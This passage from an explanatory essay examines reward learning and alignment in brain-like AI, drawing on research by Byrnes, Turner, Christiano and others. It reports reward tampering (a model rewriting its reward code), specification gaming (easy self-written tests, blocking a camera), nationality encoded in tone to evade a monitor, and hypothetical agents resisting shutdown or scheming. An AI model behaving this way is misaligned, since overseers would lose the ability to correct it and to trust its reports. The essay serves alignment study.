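Both weights start at zero. Each job ends when the room is finished, so there is no next situation to value, and the error is simply the reward minus the estimate. After each room, the learning rule changes each weight by α × error × the value of its feature. With α at 0.1, training goes like this:

| Rooms finished | Tidiness weight | Rating weight | Critic's estimate | Error on the next room |
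|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.35 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Many | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

Now suppose the world-model becomes good enough to propose two plans that the agent has never tried. The agent could forge a high rating without cleaning, which the critic scores at 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, or tidy a room that nobody will ever see or rate, which scores 0.2. The agent will choose forgery even if the reward function rewards only tidiness, because the critic's scores determine its choice and the reward function has no effect until afterwards.

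The agent prefers forgery because the designers happened to record a high rating as 2. If they had recorded it as 1, both weights would have ended at 0.5 and the two plans would have tied. Even with the original coding, many other pairs of weights predict every reward in training perfectly. With weights of 1 and 0, the agent would care only about tidiness, and with 0 and 0.5, only about ratings.

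In *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), Byrnes makes the general point that many different critics fit any given history of rewards but assign different values to situations outside it. For example, if trainers catch every lie, an agent that loses reward for lying receives exactly the same rewards as one that loses reward for getting caught. He also points out that intelligence consists largely in having new ideas, and that the critic is least reliable when judging them. The resulting failure is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that fits its training but departs from the intended one elsewhere.

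Once the agent has tried forgery, the reward function matters again. If it rewards tidiness, the forgery gets a reward of 0, the error is −0.8, and the rating weight falls from 0.4 to 0.24. The critic would score the next forgery at 0.48. If the function rewards ratings instead, the forgery gets a reward of 1, the error is +0.2, and the score rises to 0.88. With enough experience of both honest work and forgery, the tidiness weight approaches 1 and the rating weight 0 in the first case. In the second, they approach 0 and 0.5.

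So experience can correct a critic, but only after the agent has carried out the bad plan. This is tolerable when the plan is to forge a rating, but not when it is to disable the off switch. Correction also stops when the critic's prediction error reaches zero. If the cleaning agent later became able to recognise whether a customer was really pleased, that concept would gain no weight in ordinary jobs, because the critic would already predict the rewards from those jobs perfectly. Psychologists see the same effect in animals and call it blocking.

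### Critics, preference models and predictions of reward

Several parts of an AI system can produce a number that people loosely describe as its reward, and they do different jobs.

| Part | What it scores | Where its contents come from | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | What has happened | Designers, or the genome | Whenever the agent learns |
| Preference model | Answers a language model has written | People's comparisons of answers | Usually only in training |
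| Critic | Situations and plans, before the outcome is known | Rewards the agent has received | In a brain-like agent, at every choice |
| World-model's prediction of reward | Reward as a fact about the future | Any evidence, including hearsay | Whenever the agent predicts |

Some forms of RLHF train a critic alongside the preference model to help estimate which parts of an answer contributed to its score, but developers normally stop using the critic once training ends. The RLVR method that compares sixteen attempts with their average doesn't need a critic. A language model in everyday use therefore has no separate critic to evaluate its plans. If it has preferences, they are somewhere in the same weights that produce its text.

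A prediction of reward also differs from a critic's score. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, knows that it would give him very intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him mostly unmoved. Reading about a drug changes a person's predictions, but they have to take it before their wants change. Similarly, the cleaning agent might correctly predict that forgery will earn no reward and still prefer it because the critic scores it at 0.8.

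Whether this can happen depends on how the agent plans. MuZero, for example, predicts the rewards for the next few steps and uses its critic only for what lies beyond them. If r̂ stands for a predicted reward and n for the number of steps it looks ahead, a plan's score is

r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

A cleaning agent built this way would reject the forgery, as long as it correctly predicted no reward within those n steps. It would follow its reward function more faithfully, but for the same reason it would be more interested in a plan that changed the function to give more reward. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to rely on the critic's current judgement instead, as his own brain does when he thinks about cocaine.

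### Do agents want reward?

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known argument that most RL agents won't become "reward optimizers". Turner, who wrote his doctorate on RL theory, defines these as agents that reliably prefer getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

Turner gives the example of someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having such thoughts. Turner asks why an agent would start out thinking about reward, when it could just as well think about the colour of the walls.

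Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and the robot later works out that it could press the button itself. Turner sees no reason why it should. Training has strengthened its thoughts about rubbish, and it can predict that rewarding itself for pressing the button would make it stop clearing rubbish. He thinks most people don't become addicts for the same reason, because they already care about things that addiction would make them neglect.

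Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, disagrees in the comments. He expects that an agent which chooses whatever it thinks will bring reward will usually earn more than one which tries to complete the task, so training should favour the reward-seeking agent over time. Turner replies to arguments of this kind that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as much as for getting reward. He adds that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't make that their aim.

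Christiano considers the comparison with people weak evidence. He argues that human brains do much more than search for behaviour that earns reward, and that the fear of death and parents' hopes for their children don't look like products of reward learning within one lifetime.

The disagreement depends partly on how often reward fails to match the intended goal during training. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, finds Turner's view plausible if the two almost always match. But a language model that learns from human ratings could nearly always earn slightly more reward by working out which answer its rater will like best. Each small mismatch then pushes the model further towards caring about the rating itself.

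It also depends on the kind of agent. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly and don't search ahead with a world-model. Developers use these methods to train language models, so his argument applies more directly to current deep learning than to brain-like AI. He has also considered a few designs that plan with a world-model, and he thinks the main lessons still apply.

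A contributor to the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* disputes even the narrower claim, arguing that a network trained by a model-free method may develop a planning algorithm inside its weights that might pursue reward. Seth Herd, who answered the question there, thinks reward is the target for some AI systems.

Byrnes stands between Turner and Christiano. He would say only that an agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward. The critic can give value only to concepts the agent has already learned, and reward is one such concept among many. Most people want to feel good, but they want other things too. However, he thinks the brain's reward function has an outsized influence on people's goals, so *Foom & Doom 2* traces a brain-like AI's desires to its reward function.

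The three views lead to different forecasts for a more capable cleaning agent. If Christiano is right, it may eventually stop caring about rooms and ratings except as ways to raise its reward. On Turner's view, it will keep wanting whatever mixture of tidy rooms and high ratings its training strengthened. Byrnes would expect the mixture to shift with experience towards what the reward function actually rewards.

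Turner argues persuasively that reward doesn't automatically become an agent's goal. His argument is weaker for an agent that trains on thousands of unrelated tasks, since reward may be the only thing those tasks have in common. He acknowledges this but replies that such training also strengthens the rewarded activities. He also concedes that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry.

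### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Past rewards don't fully determine what an animal wants. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) found that a cue that had always come before something nasty could become attractive before the animals had a better experience with it.

Researchers put rats in a chamber where a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into their mouths. A second lever came out before sugar water, and a third came out with nothing after it. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

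The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state the animals had never been in. The next day they presented the lever without the salt water. The rats approached it the first time it appeared. They sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing.

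Later that day the rats tasted the salt water again, and this time they mostly licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as rats do when they taste something pleasant. But the lever had become attractive before they did this. Five days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the attraction had partly reversed, although they had not tasted the very strong solution since the test.

The group was small, about a dozen rats judging from the statistics, but nearly all of them behaved this way. Robinson and Berridge mention that training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to see levers as attractive. That can't be the whole explanation, because the third lever stayed unattractive.

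Other experiments had similar results. *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* describes rats that drank salt water in one compartment and plain water in another. When both compartments were empty, salt-deprived rats preferred the one where they had drunk salt, and normal rats preferred the other. Reversing the rats' salt levels reversed their preferences. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), dopamine neurons fired below their normal rate when well-fed rats tasted salt. After salt deprivation, the same taste produced larger bursts than sugar had.

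The simplest critic can't explain the lever result. If training had given the lever a value of −1, that value should have stayed the same until the rat tasted salt in its new state and found it pleasant. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) and *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* (2020) address this problem with computer models that let the animal's bodily state change the value of what it has learned.

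Byrnes offers a similar explanation in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). In his two-part model of the brain, innate circuits combine learned forecasts, such as one for the taste of salt, with the state of the body. Suppose the lever produces a salt forecast of 1, and the circuits multiply it by −1 when the body has enough salt and by +2 when it doesn't. When the rat runs short of salt, its reaction to the lever changes from −1 to +2 without any new learning.

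He has to reconcile this with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which rats did need experience. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers later tested the rats when they were thirsty but not hungry, with both devices disconnected. Only the rats that had previously had both rewards while thirsty clearly preferred the lever, while the others pressed it no more than they pulled the chain.

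Byrnes thinks timing may explain the difference. The lever withdrew after eight seconds, and the salt water arrived immediately. The thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap before they could drink. He proposes that forecasts of particular sensations fade after a few seconds or a few steps, while the critic's forecast of overall value reaches much further. In a related experiment, rats trained while hungry kept pressing a food lever when they were full, but rarely opened the flap to get the food. This fits his proposal well, but he was explaining existing results, and a prediction made in advance would be a stronger test.

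The lesson of the cleaning agent doesn't fully apply to brains, because innate circuits that respond to the body's current state influence choices as well as learned values. The rats went towards a lever that had never brought them anything pleasant, so they can't have been pursuing a remembered reward. This favours Byrnes's view that the innate part of the system continues to directly influence what the animal wants. It is not evidence about whether an animal could want the reward signal itself.

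The experiment also bears on goal stability, because an animal's preference reversed within two days without any new experience of the thing it wanted. If a brain-like AI's drives varied with its internal state, testers might learn little about its choices in one state by testing it in another, so they would need to repeat their tests in every state it might enter.

On the other hand, the same mechanism could give operators a new means of control. Byrnes suggests that if an AI had separate forecasts for curiosity, helpfulness and other drives, operators could change how much each one counted and immediately alter even its long-term plans. By contrast, changing the reward function of a simple game-playing agent changes its behaviour only gradually, as it learns. But Byrnes expects that an AI with goals for the distant future would try to take over these controls or stop people from using them.

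### Electrodes in the brain

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever to send an electric current into certain parts of their own brains. Olds later found that some rats kept pressing for 24 hours, without stopping to eat, drink or rest, until they collapsed from exhaustion.

The temporal-difference rule gives a simple account of this. Every press brings a large reward, which doesn't shrink the way the reward from food does as an animal gets full. The critic therefore keeps raising the lever's value until it exceeds that of anything else the rat could do. This learning can start once the rat has pressed the lever and experienced the result, even if it doesn't understand what a reward is.

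Human cases are rare and come from patients with serious problems. In *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (1972), Moan and Heath gave a young man a button that stimulated his brain, as part of an attempt to change his sexual orientation that would be considered abusive today. He pressed it as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when they disconnected him. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a woman with an electrode for chronic pain. At her worst she used it all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and wore a sore into the finger that turned the dial. She often tampered with the device to make it stronger. At times she begged her family to keep it from her, then demanded it back.

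*Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) treats "liking", "wanting" and learning as separate parts of reward. By this distinction, the rats' and patients' compulsive pressing is good evidence of wanting but much weaker evidence of liking, so they may not have felt intense pleasure. A machine could develop the same compulsion without feeling anything, as long as its learning rule kept raising the value of the action.

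These cases suggest that direct experience of an artificially large reward can override goals that had been stable for years. Knowing that such a reward exists has a much smaller effect, since nearly everyone has heard of addictive drugs and most people don't take them. For this reason, Turner would keep the reward button away from an AI until the AI can foresee how pressing the button would change its values, just as parents keep cocaine away from small children.

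The woman's case makes this strategy look less certain to work. She knew what the device was doing to her and wanted her family to stop her, but the craving continued. An AI with a similar conflict might still have the goal that its operators had tested and approved, but no longer act on it.

### Tampering with one's own reward

Reward tampering means changing the process that produces the reward instead of doing what the designers meant to reward. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) includes two versions of it among the sources of misalignment in RL agents: wireheading, in which the agent takes control of the reward signal, and the delusion box, in which it controls its own observations so that the world appears highly rewarding. The cleaning agent could wirehead by changing the number in its reward counter, or delude itself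 by holding a photograph of a tidy room in front of its camera.

Byrnes argues that the danger from a wireheading AI comes before it wireheads, while it is still planning. It would realise that people would soon shut it down and repair the fault. To enjoy its reward for longer, it would first have to make sure that they couldn't, perhaps by taking control of its computers and their power supply. This argument requires an AI that cares about its reward far into the future, since one that wanted only the next moment's reward would have much less reason to prepare.

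Making the critic more accurate wouldn't solve the problem, because of a dilemma Byrnes describes in *The technical alignment problem*. A critic that predicts reward perfectly gives an enormous score to hacking the reward counter, because hacking it would produce an enormous reward. An inaccurate critic may give the agent some other goal that nobody intended. Designers need a critic that scores cleaning accurately but scores hacking too low, and nobody has a reliable method for making one.

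An agent that doesn't care about reward could still have a reason to tamper. In a remark included in Turner's essay, his colleague Quintin Pope says the rubbish-clearing robot would probably want control of the reward button, to stop anyone from using it to change the robot's values. Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, but in both cases the operators lose the means of correcting the robot.

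An agent might also interfere with its critic directly. People do something like this when they talk themselves into liking a job they can't leave. An AI could control which thoughts it was having when a reward arrived, so that the credit went to the thoughts it preferred, or it could edit the critic's weights. It would have an incentive to do either if it wanted to keep further learning from changing its current goals.

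Byrnes therefore describes a risky change partway through training. A young agent has almost random goals but isn't clever enough to protect them. By the time it is, it must want people to remain able to correct it. Its trainers would have to instill that desire before the agent could resist them, and they might not know when that would be.

Experiments suggest that language models can tamper with their reward without being trained to do so. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks where it could cheat in ways that ranged from flattering users to altering a checklist. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), while a model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000. Tampering was very rare, and the researchers had designed the tasks to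 encourage cheating. The Hugging Face agents' preoccupation with their grader looks like concern about the score, but it could also be a habit they learned because it usually helped them finish tasks.

Turner's definition suggests a clearer test for both kinds of AI. Researchers could first check that a system understands the difference between finishing its task and getting reward, then let it choose one without the other. A language model would face that choice mainly during training, while a brain-like AI would face it for as long as it ran.

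## Writing the reward function

Developers who dislike what an agent has learned to want can change the rewards it learns from. This would be their main means of controlling a brain-like AI, and it at first seems a good one, because they would write the reward function themselves and could read every line and change any that caused trouble.

### One step or two

Human goals form in two steps. Evolution produced innate drives, such as a taste for sweetness. Over a lifetime, those drives and a person's experiences produce particular desires, such as a wish for the buns from one bakery. Either step can go wrong. Sweetness was a reliable sign of energy until people invented sweeteners that contain almost none, so even someone who wants exactly what her drives reward may eat food that gives her little energy.

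Byrnes expects developers to write an AI's drives in code by hand and leave only its goals to learning. In *Foom & Doom 2* he gives this as one reason he is less pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research who often compares training an AI to evolution. Byrnes takes Yudkowsky to expect that training would produce a system with inner drives that nobody chose, and that those drives would then shape its goals.

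With two steps, developers could only reward a process and hope that it produced honest drives. With one, they could reward honesty directly, if they knew how to define it, and rewrite the definition when it failed. Byrnes says only that one step is "probably better" than two. He imagines an empty slot in the program labelled "reward function" and claims that nobody knows what to put there to stop the AI from trying to kill everyone.

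A brain-like AI's reward function may not need to be long. Byrnes guesses that the human genome builds compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code, and that learning and reflection supply the rest of a person's values. Nobody has found those lines. If he is right, a reviewer could read the AI's whole reward function in an afternoon, which no one can do with a preference model because it is itself a large neural network.

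But readable code can still depend on parts that are hard to interpret. For example, a line that adds a point whenever the user is pleased is easy to follow, but the program also needs a way to detect pleasure, which may be another trained network.

### The boat and the easy tests

An agent learns from the code its programmers wrote, even when that code doesn't match what they intended. This can lead to specification gaming, and the best-known example comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people who play it try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* explains that the researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing. Instead, their agent went round in circles, hitting the same targets over and over.

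DeepMind (2020) describes the points for the blocks as a shaping reward, a small reward given along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour scores best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, this means the agent gains points for each metre it moves towards the goal and loses the same number for each metre it moves away, so travelling in a full circle earns nothing overall.

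The problem is easy to fix once someone sees the boat going in circles. Byrnes describes "the usual agent debugging loop", in which developers train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward or training environment, and try again. He expects this loop to keep working, and to stay profitable, until an agent can plan well enough to foresee being switched off. Such an agent would treat correction as an obstacle, and the simplest way to avoid it would be to look as though nothing was wrong.

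The second example is from *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve programming problems in two steps. Gemini first wrote ten tests for the program it was about to write. Another language model scored these tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote the program, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed.

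Under ordinary RL, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, such as tests that all had the same right answer. Suppose the task is to check whether a number is prime. Ten tests that all use prime numbers would be correct, but a one-line program that always answers "yes" would pass them all. The model's measured reward rose, while its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had kept back. Byrnes describes the case as one where an agent could replace the tests with code that always returns "true", but what the model did was subtler, because each test was correct on its own.

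The researchers could prevent this without noticing the cheating. Ordinary RL lets the reward for the program flow back to the step in which the model wrote the tests, so easy tests pay off later. MONA cuts that connection. It trains each step only on

reward for this step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

where the approval is a judgement, made in advance, of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. The model trained this way earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

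An agent trained with this method can't learn a long plan whose merits its overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend the method for current systems. Byrnes rules it out for brain-like AI, mainly because he thinks the AI would lose too much ability if it couldn't make the kind of long-term plans that people make.

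Current deep learning models can game their rewards too. Gemini learned to exploit its tests even after pretraining on a vast amount of human text, although the researchers had prompted it to act as a bad programmer so that RL would have something to improve. But in a brain-like AI, reward would shape nearly all of the behaviour.

### Why a penalty for drifting works in RLHF

Preference models have loopholes too, but RLHF gets by with them because it holds the language model close to its starting point. The usual objective is to maximise

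E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

x is a prompt, y is an answer, and r(x, y) is the preference model's score, which is averaged over the answers the model now gives. π is the model being trained, and π₀ is a frozen copy from before RLHF. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over π's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as π more often gives answers that π₀ rarely gave. β sets the size of the penalty for this drift.

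The best possible model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

RLHF therefore reweights the answers the old model would already give. Suppose the old model gives a sensible reply with probability 0.1 and a page repeating the word "bean" with probability 10^−12. The preference model was never trained on such a page and mistakenly scores it 10, compared with 2 for the sensible reply.

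| β | How much the scores favour "bean" | Pages of "bean" for each sensible reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 times | 1 in 34 million |
| 0.5 | 8.9 million times | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.25 | 79 trillion times | 790 |

With a strong penalty, the mistake makes no practical difference, but once the penalty's strength, β, falls below about 0.32, most of the answers are nonsense. Researchers call this over-optimization, where the preference model's score keeps rising while people judge the answers to be getting worse.

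A language model that responds to a faulty reward by printing "bean" all day is useless but harmless. Byrnes attributes the harmlessness to the weakness of the RL. Human brains also learn from reward, and people can carry out a plan that nobody has tried before and succeed the first time, as with the moon landing and some palace coups. He expects a brain-like learner with a faulty reward to make competent plans for something its designers didn't want.

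He also argues that a brain-like learner couldn't use the same restraint. A language model is already capable before RLHF, so staying close to its old behaviour keeps it capable. A learner that starts from scratch begins with random movements, and a penalty for departing from them would keep it "writhing around".

In Byrnes's earlier example, an untrained network produced a correct proof with a probability of 10^−50. By the formula, for such a proof to become as likely as the network's ordinary gibberish, its score advantage divided by β has to reach about 115, the natural logarithm of 10^50. If the advantage is 8, as it was for the beans, β has to fall below 0.07. Mistakes like the page of beans would dominate the network's output long before β was low enough for any skill to appear.

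This is a strong argument against using the penalty on a learner that starts from scratch. It is a weaker argument against using it on the hybrid Greenblatt expects, in which a language model proposes the actions, because that system would have sensible behaviour to stay close to, at least until its developers wanted it to go beyond what people already do.

### Doing no wrong and not getting caught

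Byrnes has a broader objection that applies to both game scores and preference models. He calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on an agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world, as nearly every reward function in the research literature does. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that all behaviourist reward functions will eventually produce AIs that pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control.

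A behaviourist reward can punish only the lies that somebody detects. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.5, an undetected lie earns 1, and a detected lie earns −1. If trainers catch 90% of lies and the agent can't tell which, a lie earns −0.8 on average, so the agent does better by being honest. But if it learns to recognise the 10% that would get through, it does best by telling only those lies, which raises its average reward to 0.55. Catching more lies reduces this advantage over always being honest, but doesn't remove it as long as some lies still get through.

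Farquhar and colleagues built a small example in which an agent on a grid earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step it took. The game ended as soon as a camera detected a box going into the hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera's view with one box, then pushed both boxes into the hole. The second box raised their score as long as it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents trained with MONA didn't block the camera.

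Developers could set traps, known as honeypots, that look like safe opportunities to misbehave, and punish an agent that misbehaves in them. Byrnes would use honeypots only to check an AI whose motives developers had shaped by other means. He compares the punished agent to a prisoner whom guards have caught and harshly punished after several escape attempts. If a riot left the guards dead and the front door open, with a bus waiting to take prisoners abroad, nobody would expect him to stay in his cell, because punishment taught him which attempts fail and did not make him dislike freedom.

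Byrnes argues that an agent could learn "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", even though "follow the rules" is simpler, because RL agents already learn exceptions when those exceptions earn more reward. For example, MuZero can learn to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

Rohin Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper, makes two good objections in the comments. The first is that AI assistants which watch for misbehaviour only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit their mistakes. The figures above support this. As long as the agent can't predict which lies will get through, honesty earns more reward whenever trainers catch more than a quarter of them. Byrnes has to assume that a capable agent will learn to predict which ones get through. That is plausible if the agent is much cleverer than its monitors, but Shah's second objection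 is that Byrnes treats the hostile AI as perfect and the helpful ones as flawed.

Shah's other objection is that each reward depends on what the agent did over a limited period, which is currently short, so training favours a secret grab for power only if it increases reward within that period. He concludes that scheming might happen, a much weaker claim than Byrnes's that these reward functions are doomed. Byrnes agrees that the short period protects some current systems, but he doesn't think it would protect a brain-like one. He points out that his ten-year-old son has a 30-year career plan, so people can plan much further ahead than the period covered by any reward they have received.

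### Trained judges and written rules

Shah's first point is a reason to make the judge stronger. Christiano has said he is most optimistic about RL in which the reward function gets smarter along with the agent. Defenders of trained reward models add that judging work is often easier than doing it, and that the judge can be as large a network as the agent. They also mention spam filters, trained classifiers that most spammers fail to beat.

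Byrnes replies that people can correct a spam filter after noticing the spam it missed, but this approach doesn't help with a betrayal that can't be undone. He also thinks that a judge able to keep up with a planning agent would have to plan and learn too, so developers would first need a trustworthy AI of the kind they were trying to build. Shah answers that developers could start with a trustworthy human and work upwards in small steps, using each AI to help oversee the next.

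Current practice gives Byrnes modest support. The Chinese company DeepSeek used fixed rules instead of neural reward models to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, because it found that neural reward models might be open to hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Fixed rules work for mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

Another commenter on the scheming post proposes that the reward function estimate its own uncertainty and subtract, say, five standard deviations from its score. A strange plan with a score of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 would then count as −5. Byrnes objects that any penalty for unfamiliar situations also stops an AI from having new ideas. The commenter replies that the agent could investigate cautiously, for example with a small experiment, until the uncertainty fell. This would help with plans whose scores are uncertain, but not when the function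 assigns low uncertainty to a forged rating and scores it as real.

Another approach is to write the rules in ordinary language and rely on a capable AI to understand them. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agrees that the AI would understand the rules, but he doesn't think it would therefore adopt them. He borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created humanity and explain that they meant people to eat their children but made a mistake. People would understand what their designers had intended and still refuse the correction.

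Byrnes often says that programmers have to write a reward function in code rather than in natural language, but the code can still include rules written in natural language. It could use a language model to check a description of the agent's behaviour against a written rule. But the agent would then be learning what passes the check, and a misleading description might pass just as well as good conduct.

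### Rewards that users adjust

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes that the reward function should keep learning. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton devised temporal-difference learning. They expect AI to shift from learning from human text to agents that learn continually from the results of their own actions, which makes their proposal one of the closest to brain-like AI from leading researchers.

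They want "grounded" rewards, which measure what an action did in the world rather than what an expert thought of it beforehand. A cake recipe would earn its reward from people who had eaten the cake. To let users choose the goal, a neural network would combine many such signals:

1. A user asks for something broad, such as better fitness or help with learning Spanish.
2. The network turns the request into a reward, for instance a function of heart rate, sleep and steps taken, or the user's exam results.
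3. The agent learns to increase that reward.
4. The user reports how satisfied she is, and the network adjusts the way it combines the signals.

Silver and Sutton call this a two-level optimization, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the measured signals below it. They argue that it would let people correct a bad reward step by step. If an agent's task was to make paperclips, the reward would change at the first signs of human concern, long before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They admit that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed, and that agents which act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

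In a reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes points out that an agent could raise its fitness reward by strapping the step counter to a paint shaker, drugging the user to make her sleep, or threatening to kill her unless she exercises. An agent given five years to teach someone Spanish could gather money and computing power in case they became useful, or bribe the examiner. If the reward also depended on user feedback, the agent could pressure the user into reporting that she was satisfied.

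He calls the space of possible rewards a snake pit. If the network can mix 100 signals in any proportion, but every mixture leads a powerful agent to do something terrible, then choosing the mixture cleverly doesn't help. He gives examples and offers to find the loophole in any reward function that someone writes down. This doesn't prove that every mixture is bad, but Silver and Sutton don't describe a safe one.

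Another MONA experiment gives a reason to worry about grounded rewards in particular. A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its own rewrite. In the artificial data, the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and the applicant's nationality every time. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewrite. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. MONA prevented this as long as approval depended on how the rewrite looked. When the researchers based approval on the loan decisions that followed, the model signalled nationality again.

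All of Byrnes's examples assume that the agent will look for whatever raises its reward. Turner criticizes this assumption in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, where he says it led him to waste thousands of hours proving theorems about power-seeking. If he is right, an agent that made sensible exercise plans throughout its training might keep making them.

His argument is weaker when training is varied, and *Physics of RL* supports this exception with a mathematical toy model. In the model, enough variety in training makes reasoning about reward dominant by the end, even if it is very rare at first. Silver and Sutton's agent would try to improve heart rate for one user and exam marks for another, so its training would be about as varied as possible. Nobody has built this agent, and the result is only from a toy model, but it makes Byrnes's assumption more reasonable here than for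 an agent with one narrow job.

Silver and Sutton's method of correction is likely to work while agents are weak, because it follows the same loop as debugging, with the user in place of the programmer. It stops working if the agent can prevent the user from complaining.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes hopes for a reward function that depends on what the agent is thinking as well as what it does. Two agents may both tell the truth, one because it never considered lying and the other because it judged lying too risky. A behaviourist reward function gives both the same reward, but one with access to their thoughts could punish the second.

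Programmers already use some rewards of this kind. They sometimes reward an agent for curiosity, which depends on what it already knows as well as on what it does. Byrnes thinks curiosity makes an AI harder to align, because the AI then wants something its designers don't ultimately care about. He is more hopeful about human sympathy and the wish for approval, which he believes also depend on thoughts. In his account of the brain, the predictors give the innate circuits a crude reading of what the cortex is thinking about.

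To copy this, engineers would need to find the thoughts that matter. They can't know in advance which pattern of activity will come to mean "I could deceive her", because a learner that starts from scratch forms its own concepts. It also keeps revising them, so a detector that worked in March might respond to something else by June.

The agent may also learn to fool the detector. One commenter on the scheming post points out that an agent could still learn to "follow the rules unless you can get away with it", and could get away with it by producing the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agrees and accepts that many such plans would fail. He regrets that his post doesn't explain exactly why his pessimistic argument fails for the better ones. Until someone explains this, the case against behaviourist rewards is much more developed than the case for the alternative.

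The loan experiment is the closest thing to a test. A monitor read everything the model wrote and penalised any mention of nationality, and the model hid the information so well that it incurred almost no penalty. The penalty may not have taught it to hide, though. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still kept it out of the text and encoded it in the tone. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before RL. The monitor also read only written text, which is much easier to check than a network's activity.

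The brain's predictors can keep up with changing concepts because they never stop learning. An innate signal, such as a flinch or a sweet taste, gives each predictor the right answer to learn from. To train a detector for deceptive thoughts, an engineer would need an equally dependable signal that the agent had just had such a thought.

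## Leaving out the drives or fixing them in place

Nobody knows how to write a reward function that would keep a powerful planner honest, but two researchers who take the brain as their model don't think this is a serious obstacle. Jeff Hawkins would leave the brain's drives out of the machine. Yann LeCun would build in drives that nothing can alter and have the machine check each plan against them before acting. Both expect the machine's structure to make it safe, so that nobody has to train bad behaviour out of it.

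### A cortex without the old brain

Hawkins co-founded the handheld-computer maker Palm and later the brain research company Numenta. He has since created the non-profit Thousand Brains Project. According to the introduction to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 281*, the project aims to turn his theory of the cortex into an AI that learns by sensing and moving.

His safety argument in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) starts from a division much like Byrnes's. As Chace summarises it in *A new theory of intelligence*, the "old brain" has many different parts, while the neocortex looks much the same everywhere and produces advanced intelligence. The old brain fears death and wants food, safety and sex. The neocortex builds models of the world, such as what a coffee cup feels like or what a traffic sign means. Hawkins compares these models to a map, which shows people how to reach a place but has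 no wish to go there. In his view, engineers need to copy only the neocortex to produce intelligence, so a machine would be greedy or afraid of death only if somebody deliberately made it so.

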